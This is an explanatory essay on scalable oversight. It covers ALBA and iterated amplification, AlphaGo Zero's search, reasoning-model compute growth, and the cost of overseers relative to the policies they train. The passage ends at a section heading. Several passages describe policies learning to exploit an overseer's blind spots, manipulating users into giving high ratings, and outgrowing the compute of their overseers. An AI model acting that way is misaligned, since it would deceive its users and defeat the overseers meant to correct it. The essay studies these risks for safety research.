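# Can the overseer still outspend the policy? Reasoning models and the compute balance in scalable oversight

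## What "fast policy, slow overseer" meant in the original training schemes

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on training AI systems to do work that people cannot easily judge. Training needs a signal that separates good output from bad. The rules of Go provide one, and a person can say whether a photograph shows a cat. Two designs for a city's transit system are harder to compare. In this example from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person's judgement of the designs may be very far from optimal, and data on how a system turned out takes ten years to arrive.

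From 2016 on, a family of proposals addressed this difficulty by giving the overseer more time and compute than the policy. The model in training would run quickly and use little compute, and whatever judged it would run slowly and use a lot. The rest of this section explains the reasons for this arrangement and what it was supposed to guarantee.

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in a situation $s$. For a language model the situation is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of text. The word also stands for the model in training itself. An *episode* is one complete attempt by the policy at one task, including any reasoning it writes on the way, and a *reward* is a number that scores what the policy did. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the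 Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, write the aim of the training as

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, where $\gamma$ (at most 1) discounts later rewards. A policy that answers questions usually gets one reward, at the end of the episode.

The *overseer* is whatever assigns the reward when no automatic score exists. It can be a person, another model, or a procedure that combines many model calls. Its mistakes do more damage than a wrong label in a dataset, because training pushes the policy towards anything the overseer overrates. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure but only correlated with long-term benefit. An agent that maximises it may keep up fraudulent appearances, or manipulate users into giving high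 ratings.

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano called a system *intent aligned* if it is trying to do what you want it to do. This definition doesn't depend on how well the system does it, and everything below relies on that distinction between intent and ability.

### ALBA's loop

Paul Christiano, who later worked at OpenAI, set out the arrangement in a blog post of February 2016, *ALBA: An explicit proposal for aligned AI*. The proposal is a loop:

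1. Begin with a fast agent that is aligned but not very capable. A person can train the first one directly, since its output is still simple enough for a person to judge.
2. Let this agent think for a long time. The result is a slow system that is more capable than the fast agent inside it.
3. Use the slow system to define a reward. It looks at what a new agent did and returns a score.
4. Train the new agent by reinforcement learning to earn that reward. The new agent is an ordinary learned model that answers without going through the long deliberation, so it is fast.
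5. Put the new agent in the place of the old one and go back to step 2.

Write $H$ for the person, $A_n$ for the fast agent after $n$ rounds, and $\mathrm{Amplify}(A_n)$ for the slow system that comes from giving $A_n$ a lot of time. If $\mathrm{Train}(J)$ means "train a fast agent with $J$ as its overseer", the whole scheme is

$$A_0 = \mathrm{Train}(H), \qquad A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Train}(\mathrm{Amplify}(A_n))$$

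Step 2 now goes by the name *amplification*, and step 4 by the name *distillation*.

Other people were supposed to develop the learning algorithm, while alignment research supplied a reward function that was safe to maximise. In slides from a talk, Christiano (2017) described the scheme as an aligned analogue of model-free reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error, with no model of the environment) and named producing the reward function as a key challenge. The same slide includes a mock line of Python, "from capabilities import RL". ALBA also had a rule for how often it was feasible to run the slow overseer, and it relied on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where only some episodes receive a reward.

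### The same loop in AlphaGo Zero

By 2018 the loop had become better known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). In IDA, a person is always part of the slow system. Suppose the task is to be a good personal assistant. The person asks one copy of the current model to find a meeting time and another to work on the household budget, reads their answers, and decides what to do. Together, the person and the copies are slower than one copy but make better decisions. A new model then learns to reproduce those decisions quickly, either by imitation, which means predicting the slow system's answer, or by reinforcement learning, as in ALBA.

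A simple count shows why alternating the two steps is attractive. Suppose the slow system is one person and two copies of the model, and the model starts out useless. After one round of perfect imitation, the model stands in for one person. After two rounds it stands in for three (the person, plus two copies worth one person each), and after $n$ rounds for $2^n - 1$. Ten rounds give 1,023 people, yet each round uses only one person and two model calls. Christiano and colleagues describe the hoped-for result as an approximation to an exponentially large team. The count holds only if each distillation is faithful and a call to the model takes about as much compute in round ten as in round one.

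AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind announced in October 2017, runs such a loop on a problem where the score is beyond dispute. It has one neural network, which takes a board position $s$ and returns two things: a probability for each legal move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of who will win. One pass through the network is the fast policy. The slow system is Monte Carlo tree search, and it works like this:

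- A simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves, guided by $\mathbf{p}$ and by the values found so far, until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined.
- The network evaluates that position, and the search passes the value back up the line of moves that led there. As Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain, the program does without the fast random playouts of earlier Go programs and relies on the network's evaluation instead.
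- After 1,600 simulations the search has a new distribution over moves, $\pi$, which is better than $\mathbf{p}$. The program plays a move from it.

Let $z$ be the result of the finished game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how each position becomes a training triple $(s, \pi, z)$. Training then moves $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\pi$ and $v$ towards $z$, so the network learns to predict immediately what the search would conclude after 1,600 steps. A better network improves the next search, and the cycle repeats. Within days of the announcement, Christiano (2017) pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that this matched his own scheme, because the search amplifies the network and the network "chases this moving target."

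Each simulation takes roughly one network evaluation, so the slow system uses on the order of 1,600 times as much compute per move as the fast one. Liu and Wang's paper gives the published ratings as 3,055 Elo for the raw network and 5,185 with search. Elo is a scale of relative playing strength on which a player rated $d$ points higher should score $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of the available game points. Taken literally, a gap of 2,130 means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. The gap is plainly enormous, although the scale is an extrapolation at such distances because nobody plays that many games.

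The raw network is itself a strong player. A contributor to the forum thread *Is AlphaZero any good without the tree search* places it about 100 points below AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that beat the professional Fan Hui. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) concludes from the same gap that training the network longer does not look like an easy substitute for the search.

Later measurements on KataGo, another strong Go program, fill in the curve between the two ends. Without search, KataGo rates about 2,738 on the scale for human professionals, which is the level of a weak professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a gain of about 325 points from 8 simulations per move and about 1,762 points from 512, with superhuman play beyond 128. Strength rises with the logarithm of the search, by about 240 points for each of the six doublings from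 8 to 512. In Go, at least, a slow overseer could always get stronger by searching more, but each gain of that size required doubling its compute.

### Why the deployed agent had to be fast

The asymmetry served two purposes, one of them commercial. In the 2017 slides, Christiano states the goal as producing aligned versions of whatever AI systems work. If an aligned version costs much more to run than the ordinary one, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment, unaligned systems gain influence, and the matter becomes a legal and political problem. How hard that problem is depends on how close the aligned version comes to matching the ordinary one.

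Distillation addressed that by confining the slow overseer to training. The developer ships $A_n$, an ordinary learned model that takes as much compute to run as an unaligned rival of the same size. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) later distinguished *performance competitiveness*, whether the finished system does as well as its rivals, from *training competitiveness*, whether a developer can afford to produce it. IDA had a fairly direct case for the first but much less of one for the second, and in 2018 it was still an open question whether the training process would be practical in time and resources.

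Some readers also doubted the performance half. In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, one reader argued that a distillation step people can trust must restrict which models training may find, and that an unrestricted search will tend to find stronger ones. The commenter gave a 5% chance that an aligned IDA agent would take at most twice as long to build as an unrestricted one, a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. Christiano was more hopeful. In a 2017 statement quoted in the same thread, he put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work for state-of-the-art model-free agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". These guesses were made before anyone had trained a large language model this way, and they mostly show how widely people disagreed.

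AlphaGo Zero is an awkward precedent for IDA because it still runs the search during matches. Its distilled network alone would be more than 2,000 Elo points weaker. The system that achieved the famous results is therefore the *amplified* one, which uses compute for search at every move. A rival that spends compute at the moment of use will beat a distilled agent that doesn't. The case for IDA's competitiveness assumed that the rival would also be a fast model.

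### Why the overseer had to be slow

The asymmetry was also meant to provide safety. An overseer needs a *capability margin*, meaning that it has to be better at judging an answer than the policy is at finding flaws in its judgement. ALBA's argument for this is an induction that rests on two lemmas.

According to the *bootstrapping lemma*, if the fast agent $A_n$ is aligned, then the slow system $\mathrm{Amplify}(A_n)$ is aligned too, and more capable. The reasoning is that an agent trying to do what its user wants should keep trying when it has more time to think.

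According to the *oversight lemma*, which covers distillation, if the overseer is aligned and more capable than the agent it trains, the trained agent will be aligned too. A bad action could earn a high reward only if the overseer missed what was wrong with it, and a more capable overseer should notice.

A person can vouch for $A_0$. Bootstrapping then carries alignment to $\mathrm{Amplify}(A_0)$, oversight carries it to $A_1$, and so on upwards. For the chain to be both useful and safe, the capabilities must stand in this order at every round:

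$$A_n \;<\; A_{n+1} \;<\; \mathrm{Amplify}(A_n)$$

The left inequality represents progress, and the right one represents the capability margin. The margin is more demanding than it looks because the overseer of $A_{n+1}$ consists of copies of $A_n$, the older and weaker agent. Slow thinking has to more than make up for the difference in raw ability between the two generations.

Both lemmas can be disputed. One objection to bootstrapping is that an agent may not stay aligned as it becomes more capable. For example, a reward might track human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. An agent too weak to leave those circumstances would look aligned under it, but with a thousand times as long to plan, the same agent might reach circumstances where the reward no longer tracks human happiness. Christiano accepted a version of this objection for search. In his post on AlphaGo Zero, he wrote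 that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, whereas letting a nearly aligned agent "think longer" might.

Go cannot settle the matter because people measure a Go program on a single axis. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) observes that they see no distinction there between alignment and capability. A simulated game of Go also has a winner even when both sides play at random, so the network learns from real results however poor the early searches are. OpenAI made a similar distinction when it announced the 2018 work, saying that AlphaGo Zero's method reinforces a training signal that already exists, while iterated amplification has to build the signal as it goes.

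Christiano himself identified a weak step in the oversight lemma. Even if the overseer is more capable overall, the agent may notice a consideration that the overseer missed. Suppose a policy works through a few thousand transit designs and settles on one because an oddity in the ridership model makes it look better than it is. The overseer sees only that design, and nothing in it points to the oddity, so the overseer must find the oddity on its own to mark the design down. Reinforcement learning makes such misses more common than they would be by chance, because a policy trained on the overseer's score gets better at producing answers whose faults the overseer does not find.

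Go has an example of this too. The paper that reports the KataGo figures above mainly shows that policies trained against superhuman Go programs can beat them. Two thousand points of Elo measure strength against ordinary opponents, but an overseer's position is much closer to that of a player whose opponent optimises against that player in particular.

The policy's speed matters for safety as well as cost. If the policy answers in one quick pass, it has little chance to find things the overseer will miss, and an overseer with a thousand times the compute has a fair chance of finding whatever the policy found. The oversight lemma is stated only in terms of capability, but in practice the proposals got that capability by giving the overseer more time to think than the policy.

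### What the 2018 experiments trained

Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on five toy problems. In each one, the model, $X$, is a small Transformer (the network design behind today's language models). It receives a context, such as a graph with 64 vertices and 128 edges, and a question about it. A hard-coded algorithm stands in for the human expert. The algorithm splits the question into subquestions, which $X$ answers, and then combines the answers. It can also look up single facts.

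| Task | Question | How the expert splits it | Calls to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does the $k$-th power of a permutation send $x$? | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then combine | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains $x$? | Find a vertex nearer the labelled one, and ask about that | 20,000 |
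| Shortest path | How far is it from $x$ to $y$? | Find the first vertex on the path, and ask from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of $f$ over all inputs that match a pattern? | Fill the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |

To find where the 40th power of a permutation sends $x$, the expert asks $X$ where the 20th power sends $x$, receives $y$, and then asks where the 20th power sends $y$.

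Four processes ran side by side. The expert answered sampled questions with $X$'s help, and the system recorded every decision. A second model, $H'$, learned to predict those decisions, which spared the expert most of the work. $H'$ and $X$ together then answered a much larger stock of questions, and $X$ learned to predict the resulting answers directly, without splitting the questions into subquestions. At the start $X$ was random and its subanswers were useless, so it could learn to answer only the questions that the expert answered without help. Once $X$ answered those reliably, it could help answer the questions one level up, and so on.

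$X$ learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than an identical model trained on the true answers. It needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the expert shown in the table, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples. $X$ always stayed somewhat less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. The amplified system did slightly worse on questions of one depth than $X$ did on questions one level shallower, because it needed several subanswers to be right at once, but the errors stayed small in these tasks.

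The amplified system made between 3 and 10 calls each to $X$ and $H'$ for every answer, but the whole procedure used only about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training. This was because each stored answer was used for about ten training steps, so producing it took about as much computation as learning from it. Encoding the context once and asking many questions about it also sped training up by an order of magnitude. When the model learns by imitation, stored answers remain useful for a while. Rewards are less reusable because each one scores a particular attempt by the policy, and a new attempt needs a new evaluation.

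Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their hard-coded decomposition gives no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They also trained $X$ by imitation, although they suspected that many important applications would train on a learned reward instead. Imitation doesn't test the oversight lemma, because a model that only copies answers gets no reward for finding the judge's blind spots. $X$ was also as fast as a policy can be, since it read the question and wrote a few symbols with no reasoning in between.

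## How much a reasoning model spends on one answer

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to work through a problem in a long written *chain of thought* before it answers. Language models produce text in *tokens*, fragments of about a word or less, and each token requires another pass through the network. A reasoning model commonly writes thousands of tokens for one answer. *Inference-time scaling* means getting better answers by using more compute per answer, without changing the model's weights. The original scalable oversight proposals reserved this extra compute for the overseer.

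### How training lengthens answers

The best-documented early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started with a base model trained only to predict text and prompted it to reason before answering. A program rewarded correct results, checking answers against a known solution or running code against tests. A second reward of equal weight covered the format. Neither reward depended on the length of the response.

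For each question, the policy made 16 attempts. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scored each attempt against the others in its group. If the $G$ attempts earned rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of attempt $i$ was

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and only those four went back to check a step. Each of the four gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each of the others gets about −0.6. The update reinforces the checking along with the answer, so later attempts contain more checking and run longer. Length keeps growing as long as the extra text makes a correct answer more likely.

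R1-Zero's average response grew steadily during the training run, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek capped attempts at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 after that, and both length and accuracy jumped when the cap went up. The run took 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total.

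Answers don't always get longer during reinforcement learning. *Rank-R1* (2025) used it to train models that rank search results, and the reward rose throughout training while the answers got no noticeably longer. The paper suggests two possible reasons. One may be that the models had already learned to follow instructions before this training, and the other that ranking passages needs less reasoning than mathematics. The examples DeepSeek collected to fine-tune R1 also vary in length by task, averaging 7,436 tokens for code, 6,094 for mathematics and 1,420 for general requests.

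The cap on response length during training also affects how many tokens a model uses. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate the model, training responses settled at around 5,000 tokens in a project with a 16,000-token cap and around 9,000 in one with a 24,000-token cap. Sound reasoning that is cut off by too low a cap earns zero reward, so developers have a reason to raise the cap.

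### Ord's estimates and Epoch AI's reply

Training improves a model's answers at a given length and also makes much longer chains of thought worth writing. Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate these effects by comparing Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier model, commonly called Sonnet 3.6, that he assumed was its base.

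Ord plotted benchmark scores against the number of output tokens, on a logarithmic scale. Sonnet 3.7's scores at different lengths fall roughly on a straight line, and Sonnet 3.6's score is a little below it. The vertical gap at Sonnet 3.6's length shows how much training improved the score at the same output length. The rest of the improvement comes from producing more tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
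|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5 the chains were up to 30 times as long as the base model's answers, so each answer took up to 30 times as much compute. The table shows that most of the improvement requires this extra compute for every answer. But Sonnet 3.6 would probably not have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much, because training made the long chains useful. The comparison also covers only one pair of models from one company, and the straight line must bend before it reaches 100%, although Ord finds the same ordering with an S-shaped curve.

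Ord's second estimate compares the price of the two kinds of scaling. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of AIME accuracy against compute, one for reinforcement learning and one for inference. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord reads both as straight lines on a logarithmic axis:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{compute})$$

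With 100 times more inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%, so $b$ is about 30 points per factor of ten. With 100 times more reinforcement learning compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, which Ord treats as half the slope. At that slope, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take four factors of ten instead of two, which gives Ord's rule that 100 times more inference compute matches 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The 10,000 figure depends on rounding the slope to half, and using the 33% and 66% readings directly gives about 4,300.

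Ord checked the rule against OpenAI's next models. Scores for o1 and its successor o3 rose from about 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold, which is close to the slope the rule predicts. The rule also implies that ten times more training should raise scores about as much as using three times more tokens. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 reaches o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 has a similar advantage over o3, but Ord had to assume that its training also increased tenfold.

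Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agreed that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, and added that training also lets a model do tasks that the earlier model couldn't do with any amount of inference. But it disputed how long the higher inference cost lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell only by a factor of roughly three in eight months, or about five at an annual rate. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

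Cheaper hardware, more efficient inference software, smaller models that match older large ones, and training that condenses long reasoning into short reasoning all contribute to that fall. Epoch acknowledges that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained on a larger model's output tend to do disproportionately well on them.

Epoch's other objection is to the 10,000 figure, which rests on slopes read from a few points. A better training algorithm can change the slope, and Epoch cites a much smaller experiment in which one algorithm's slope was more than twice GRPO's. Epoch also complained that the o1 charts have no numbers on the compute axis. Ord partly answers this with a later version of the charts that marks relative compute, but the evidence still comes from one company's models and mostly from one kind of test. The 10,000 is best treated as a guess at the order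 of magnitude. The finding that gains come with longer episodes is much firmer, since both sides accept it and R1-Zero's training shows it directly.

### From a short answer to a three-day attempt

Papers on training infrastructure from 2026 report the length of episodes, which engineers call *rollouts*. In *CTRL* (2026), a model in thinking mode produced twelve times as many tokens as a base model over the same number of responses. The median response in thinking mode was 8,519 tokens, and a 16,000-token cap cut off 19.1% of responses, so the thinking mode would have produced even more tokens without the cap. Since its average could not exceed the cap, the base model's average must have been below about 1,400 tokens.

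A few answers can run much longer than the average. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which covers a model for a language with little training data, the larger model's episodes averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the wall-clock time.

Agents use even more compute and time. An agent alternates between writing and acting, for example by running a program and reading the result, and may do this dozens of times in one episode. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) note in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that, besides generating tokens, the model has to process a growing context repeatedly and wait for its tools.

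*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a large agentic reinforcement learning run that used about 10,500 GPUs for about four weeks and generated over 100 million episodes. That comes to roughly 7 million GPU-hours, or an average of at most about four minutes of one GPU's time per episode, including weight updates. Pretraining the same model took 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours. If all the GPUs were busy throughout the run, reinforcement learning used more than twice as much GPU time as pretraining. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning for the first reasoning models used around 1% of their pretraining compute.

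Attempts at open research problems are at the far end of the spending range. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) gave five AI models one attempt each at 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours, and a solution had to be a formal proof that a program could check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours. The other four models solved none.

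Further attempts with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five solved problems. The cheapest solution cost $47 and took 5 hours, and the most expensive cost $1,384 and took 84 hours. Even on a single conjecture, the cost of six successful attempts ranged from $47 to $271. All the attempts, including the many that failed, cost over $220,000. These results show how much a current model can usefully spend on one task, but they come from tests of finished models, and nobody has reported training on millions of episodes this long.

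Converting tokens to dollars allows a rough comparison of the two ends of the range. Epoch AI relayed an estimate in 2025 that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $1 million and generated about 2 trillion tokens, or 50 cents per million tokens. The totals look too high, because R1-Zero's caps would have limited that run to about 0.2 trillion tokens even if every attempt had reached them, but the price per token doesn't depend on the totals. At that price, one of R1's average fine-tuning examples, 5,355 tokens long, costs about a quarter of a cent to produce. An attempt that uses the full $300 costs about 100,000 times as much. The comparison mixes one model's estimated compute cost with another's retail price, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

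### Where the training compute goes

The time for one step of reinforcement learning has four parts. In Gholipour and colleagues' notation,

$$T_{\text{step}} = T_{\text{roll}} + T_{\text{rew}} + T_{\text{upd}} + T_{\text{sync}}$$

The terms are the times taken to generate the episodes, score them, update the weights, and copy the new weights to the machines that generate the next batch. The sum applies when the four phases run one after another. Many systems overlap them, so they train on episodes from a slightly outdated policy.

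Generation usually takes most of the time in a training step. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and over 90%. In their own runs, it took 49% with ordinary production-style responses and 58% with long chains of thought. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports about 95% for small agents that take up to 30 actions per episode. The two models in *CantoneseLLM v2* spent 81% and 87% of a typical step on generation once their reasoning had grown long, up from 37% and 23% in an earlier stage of training.

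Training runs also devote most of their hardware to generation. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a software-engineering run with three machines generating episodes for each one that trains. Beam's ratio of inference to training GPUs ranged from 3.9 to 5.4, or about 80% to 84% of the GPUs on generation. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open models, reports 20 machines for inference and 8 for training in its 32-billion-parameter run, and 7 and 2 in its 7-billion-parameter run. The training machines spent about three quarters of their time waiting for data. Adjusting for this idle time, the paper puts the ratio of inference to training compute at about 14 for the smaller model and about 5 for the larger one, although the same calculation gives about 10 for the larger one.

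These figures measure machine time, and counting arithmetic operations would give a different result. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes about 6, so the update does more arithmetic than the generation. Generation is slower because, as *SortedRL* (2026) explains, the GPU has to keep reloading the model's weights and the stored context from memory as it generates tokens. A budget in operations will therefore understate the machine time the policy's episodes take, so GPU-hours are the safer unit.

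If all 16 attempts at a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them, even though they cost as much to generate as any other group. The cost per useful episode is therefore the cost per episode divided by the fraction of groups in which rewards vary.

Scoring takes very little time in most of these runs. In the first stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, it took about eleven seconds (0.003 hours) over 150 steps because the rewards were simple to compute. But slower checks already cause problems. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because evaluating each attempt took too long. An overseer that writes out its own reasoning would also need compute for generation, and the *cost ratio* is that compute divided by what the policy uses to generate its answer.

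### The frontier and the fixed task

Ord is largely measuring spending at the frontier, which rises as each new model attempts tasks that earlier ones could not do, while Epoch AI is largely measuring spending on a fixed task, which falls. If Epoch's trend held for Erdős problems, one as hard as a problem that costs $300 to solve today would cost $30 to $60 in a year. By then, people would be spending $300 to have the newest models work on harder problems.

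*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, identifies two causes of the rise in compute per answer at the frontier. A model may use more compute on the same task, or it may take on a larger task that would also have cost more to give to a person. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the second kind, though it illustrates the point with invented data. The difference matters to an overseer because a larger task usually leaves more work to inspect, while a longer chain of thought on the same problem can end in the same one-line answer.

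Training keeps the policy working near the limit of its ability. The policy learns nothing from a group of attempts that all succeed, so developers remove questions that have become too easy, as *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes for Olmo 3. This removes the questions that take little compute to answer. The remaining questions tend to need long episodes, and the overseer's compute budget has to keep pace with them.

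## Working out the overseer's cost relative to the policy's

Let $P$ be the cost of one policy episode, $V$ the cost of one overseer evaluation, and $f$ the *oversight fraction*, the share of episodes that the overseer evaluates. The policy runs on every episode and the overseer on a fraction $f$ of them, so the average cost of an episode in training is

$$C = P + fV = P(1 + fk), \qquad k = \frac{V}{P}$$

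where $k$ is the cost ratio. A budget $B$ buys $N = B/(P + fV)$ episodes, and the overseer evaluates $fN$ of them. Strictly, $P$ should include the weight updates as well. In the Olmo 3 runs, where inference took roughly 5 to 14 times as much compute as training, that would add 7% to 20%. The examples below leave it out.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, use nearly the same arithmetic for a system that answers a question many times and picks the best answer. A *generative verifier*, a model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, checks each answer $v$ times. The compute for $S$ answers is proportional to $S(1 + \lambda v)$, where $\lambda$ is the length of one check divided by the length of one answer. They set $\lambda$ to 2 for a verifier trained for the job and 1 for a model they only prompted to check. At their largest setting,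 32 checks per answer, the trained verifier gives $k = 64$, so checking took over 98% of the compute.

### Christiano's one-tenth rule

In a forum discussion, a reader asked Christiano why an expensive overseer wouldn't make his scheme uncompetitive with developers who used cheap rewards. He replied that the scheme would stay competitive only if the overseer evaluated episodes rarely enough. An overseer 10 times as expensive as the policy has to run on fewer than a tenth of the episodes.

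The rule follows from requiring that the overseer's total bill stay below the policy's:

$$fV < P \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad f < \frac{P}{V} = \frac{1}{k}$$

ALBA had already stated the same condition in general form, with the affordable fraction being roughly the policy's cost divided by the cost of supervision. At exactly that fraction, $C = 2P$, so both conditions allow oversight to double the cost of training.

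Doubling is a convention, and a developer can choose another limit. If oversight may add up to $h$ times the policy's compute, the developer can oversee a fraction $f = h/k$ of episodes. With $k = 10$, a developer who tolerates only a 10% increase can oversee 1% of episodes, and one who oversees all of them uses $11P$ per episode. Christiano didn't treat doubling as a hard limit. He said even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning, depending on how well reinforcement learning works.

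The formula gives the fraction a developer can afford, but training may need a different fraction. Arbital's *ai control on cheap* gives a reason to hope that training needs only a small one. It presents the intuition that the amount of expensive feedback needed depends on how much harder it is to satisfy people's preferences than to do the underlying task, because all the other training data remains useful without labels.

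If it is right, training needs some number $M$ of evaluations, however many episodes the policy runs, and the total compute is $NP + MV$. Suppose $M$ is 50,000 and $k$ is 10. In a run of 5 million episodes, the overseer adds 10% to the policy's compute. In a run of 50,000 episodes, the overseer has to evaluate every one, and the total is 11 times the policy's compute. Longer episodes mean fewer episodes for the same compute, which brings training closer to the second case.

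### When the policy's episodes get longer

How $k$ changes as the policy reasons for longer depends on the type of overseer. A *fixed-compute* overseer, such as a model that looks at the final answer and thinks for a set length, uses the same compute however long the policy reasoned. A *policy-built* overseer consists of calls to the policy, as in IDA, so it uses more compute whenever the policy does.

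The table compares the two overseers at three episode lengths, using illustrative numbers. Per evaluation, the fixed-cost overseer uses 100,000 tokens and the policy-built one makes 10 policy calls. Each overseer evaluates every episode, and the budget is $10^{12}$ tokens.

| Policy tokens per episode | Fixed-cost overseer: cost ratio | Episodes in budget | Policy-built overseer: cost ratio | Episodes in budget |
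|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 9.9 million | 10 | 91 million |
| 100,000 | 1 | 5 million | 10 | 910,000 |
| 10 million | 0.01 | 99,000 | 10 | 9,100 |

The overseer uses a fixed amount of compute, which is 99% of the budget in the top row, half in the middle row and 1% in the bottom row. Its share falls only because the policy uses more compute. In the bottom row, the policy has 100 times as much compute as the overseer, whereas the original proposals relied on the overseer having far more than the policy.

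With 100,000 tokens in all, this overseer could read at most 1% of a 10-million-token episode, even if it wrote nothing, so it would have to judge the final answer or a summary. A bigger token allowance would not fully solve this, because a model can only take in so much at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, so the overseer would need at least ten passes to read the episode and some way to combine the findings. Prompts above 272,000 tokens also cost twice as much per token to read, so reading the episode in 37 smaller pieces would be cheaper than reading it in ten large ones.

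With the policy-built overseer, the ratio stays at 10 and oversight takes 91% of the budget in every row, but the number of episodes falls by a factor of 10,000. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts. Running and overseeing that many episodes of 10 million tokens each would take about $5.8 \times 10^{14}$ tokens. At the 50 cents per million tokens that Epoch AI relayed for DeepSeek's training, that would cost roughly $290 million, including $27 million for the policy.

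Overseeing fewer episodes helps more than one might expect. At the one-tenth rule's limit, the budget in the bottom row covers 50,000 episodes, of which the overseer evaluates 5,000. That is 5.5 times as many episodes as when the overseer evaluates every one, with only 45% fewer evaluations. These ratios are the same in the other rows because they depend only on $k$.

In ALBA's loop, the overseer consists of copies of the previous agent, which may be faster than the one in training. If the new policy's episodes are twice as long as its predecessor's, ten calls to the predecessor use as much compute as five new episodes. This saves compute by narrowing the gap in thinking time between the overseer and the policy, but that gap was the source of the overseer's capability margin.

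The ratio can also change during a run if the policy's answers get longer, as R1-Zero's did. Suppose a policy starts at 500 tokens per episode and ends at 10,000. With an overseer that uses 100,000 tokens per episode, $k$ falls from 200 to 10, and the fraction of episodes the budget covers rises from 0.5% to 10%. A developer who fixes $f$ at the start will, by the end, be overseeing far fewer episodes than the budget allows.

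A person with a set amount of time per answer is also a fixed-cost overseer. Suppose an expert review costs $100. That is 40,000 times the cost of an R1-style answer at a quarter of a cent, but only a third as much as one of the $300 attempts at an Erdős problem. Reviewing every such attempt would add 33% to the developer's bill. The limit may be the supply of experts rather than money, though. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that AI systems can produce candidate solutions faster than the available experts can review them.

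### A tree of subquestions

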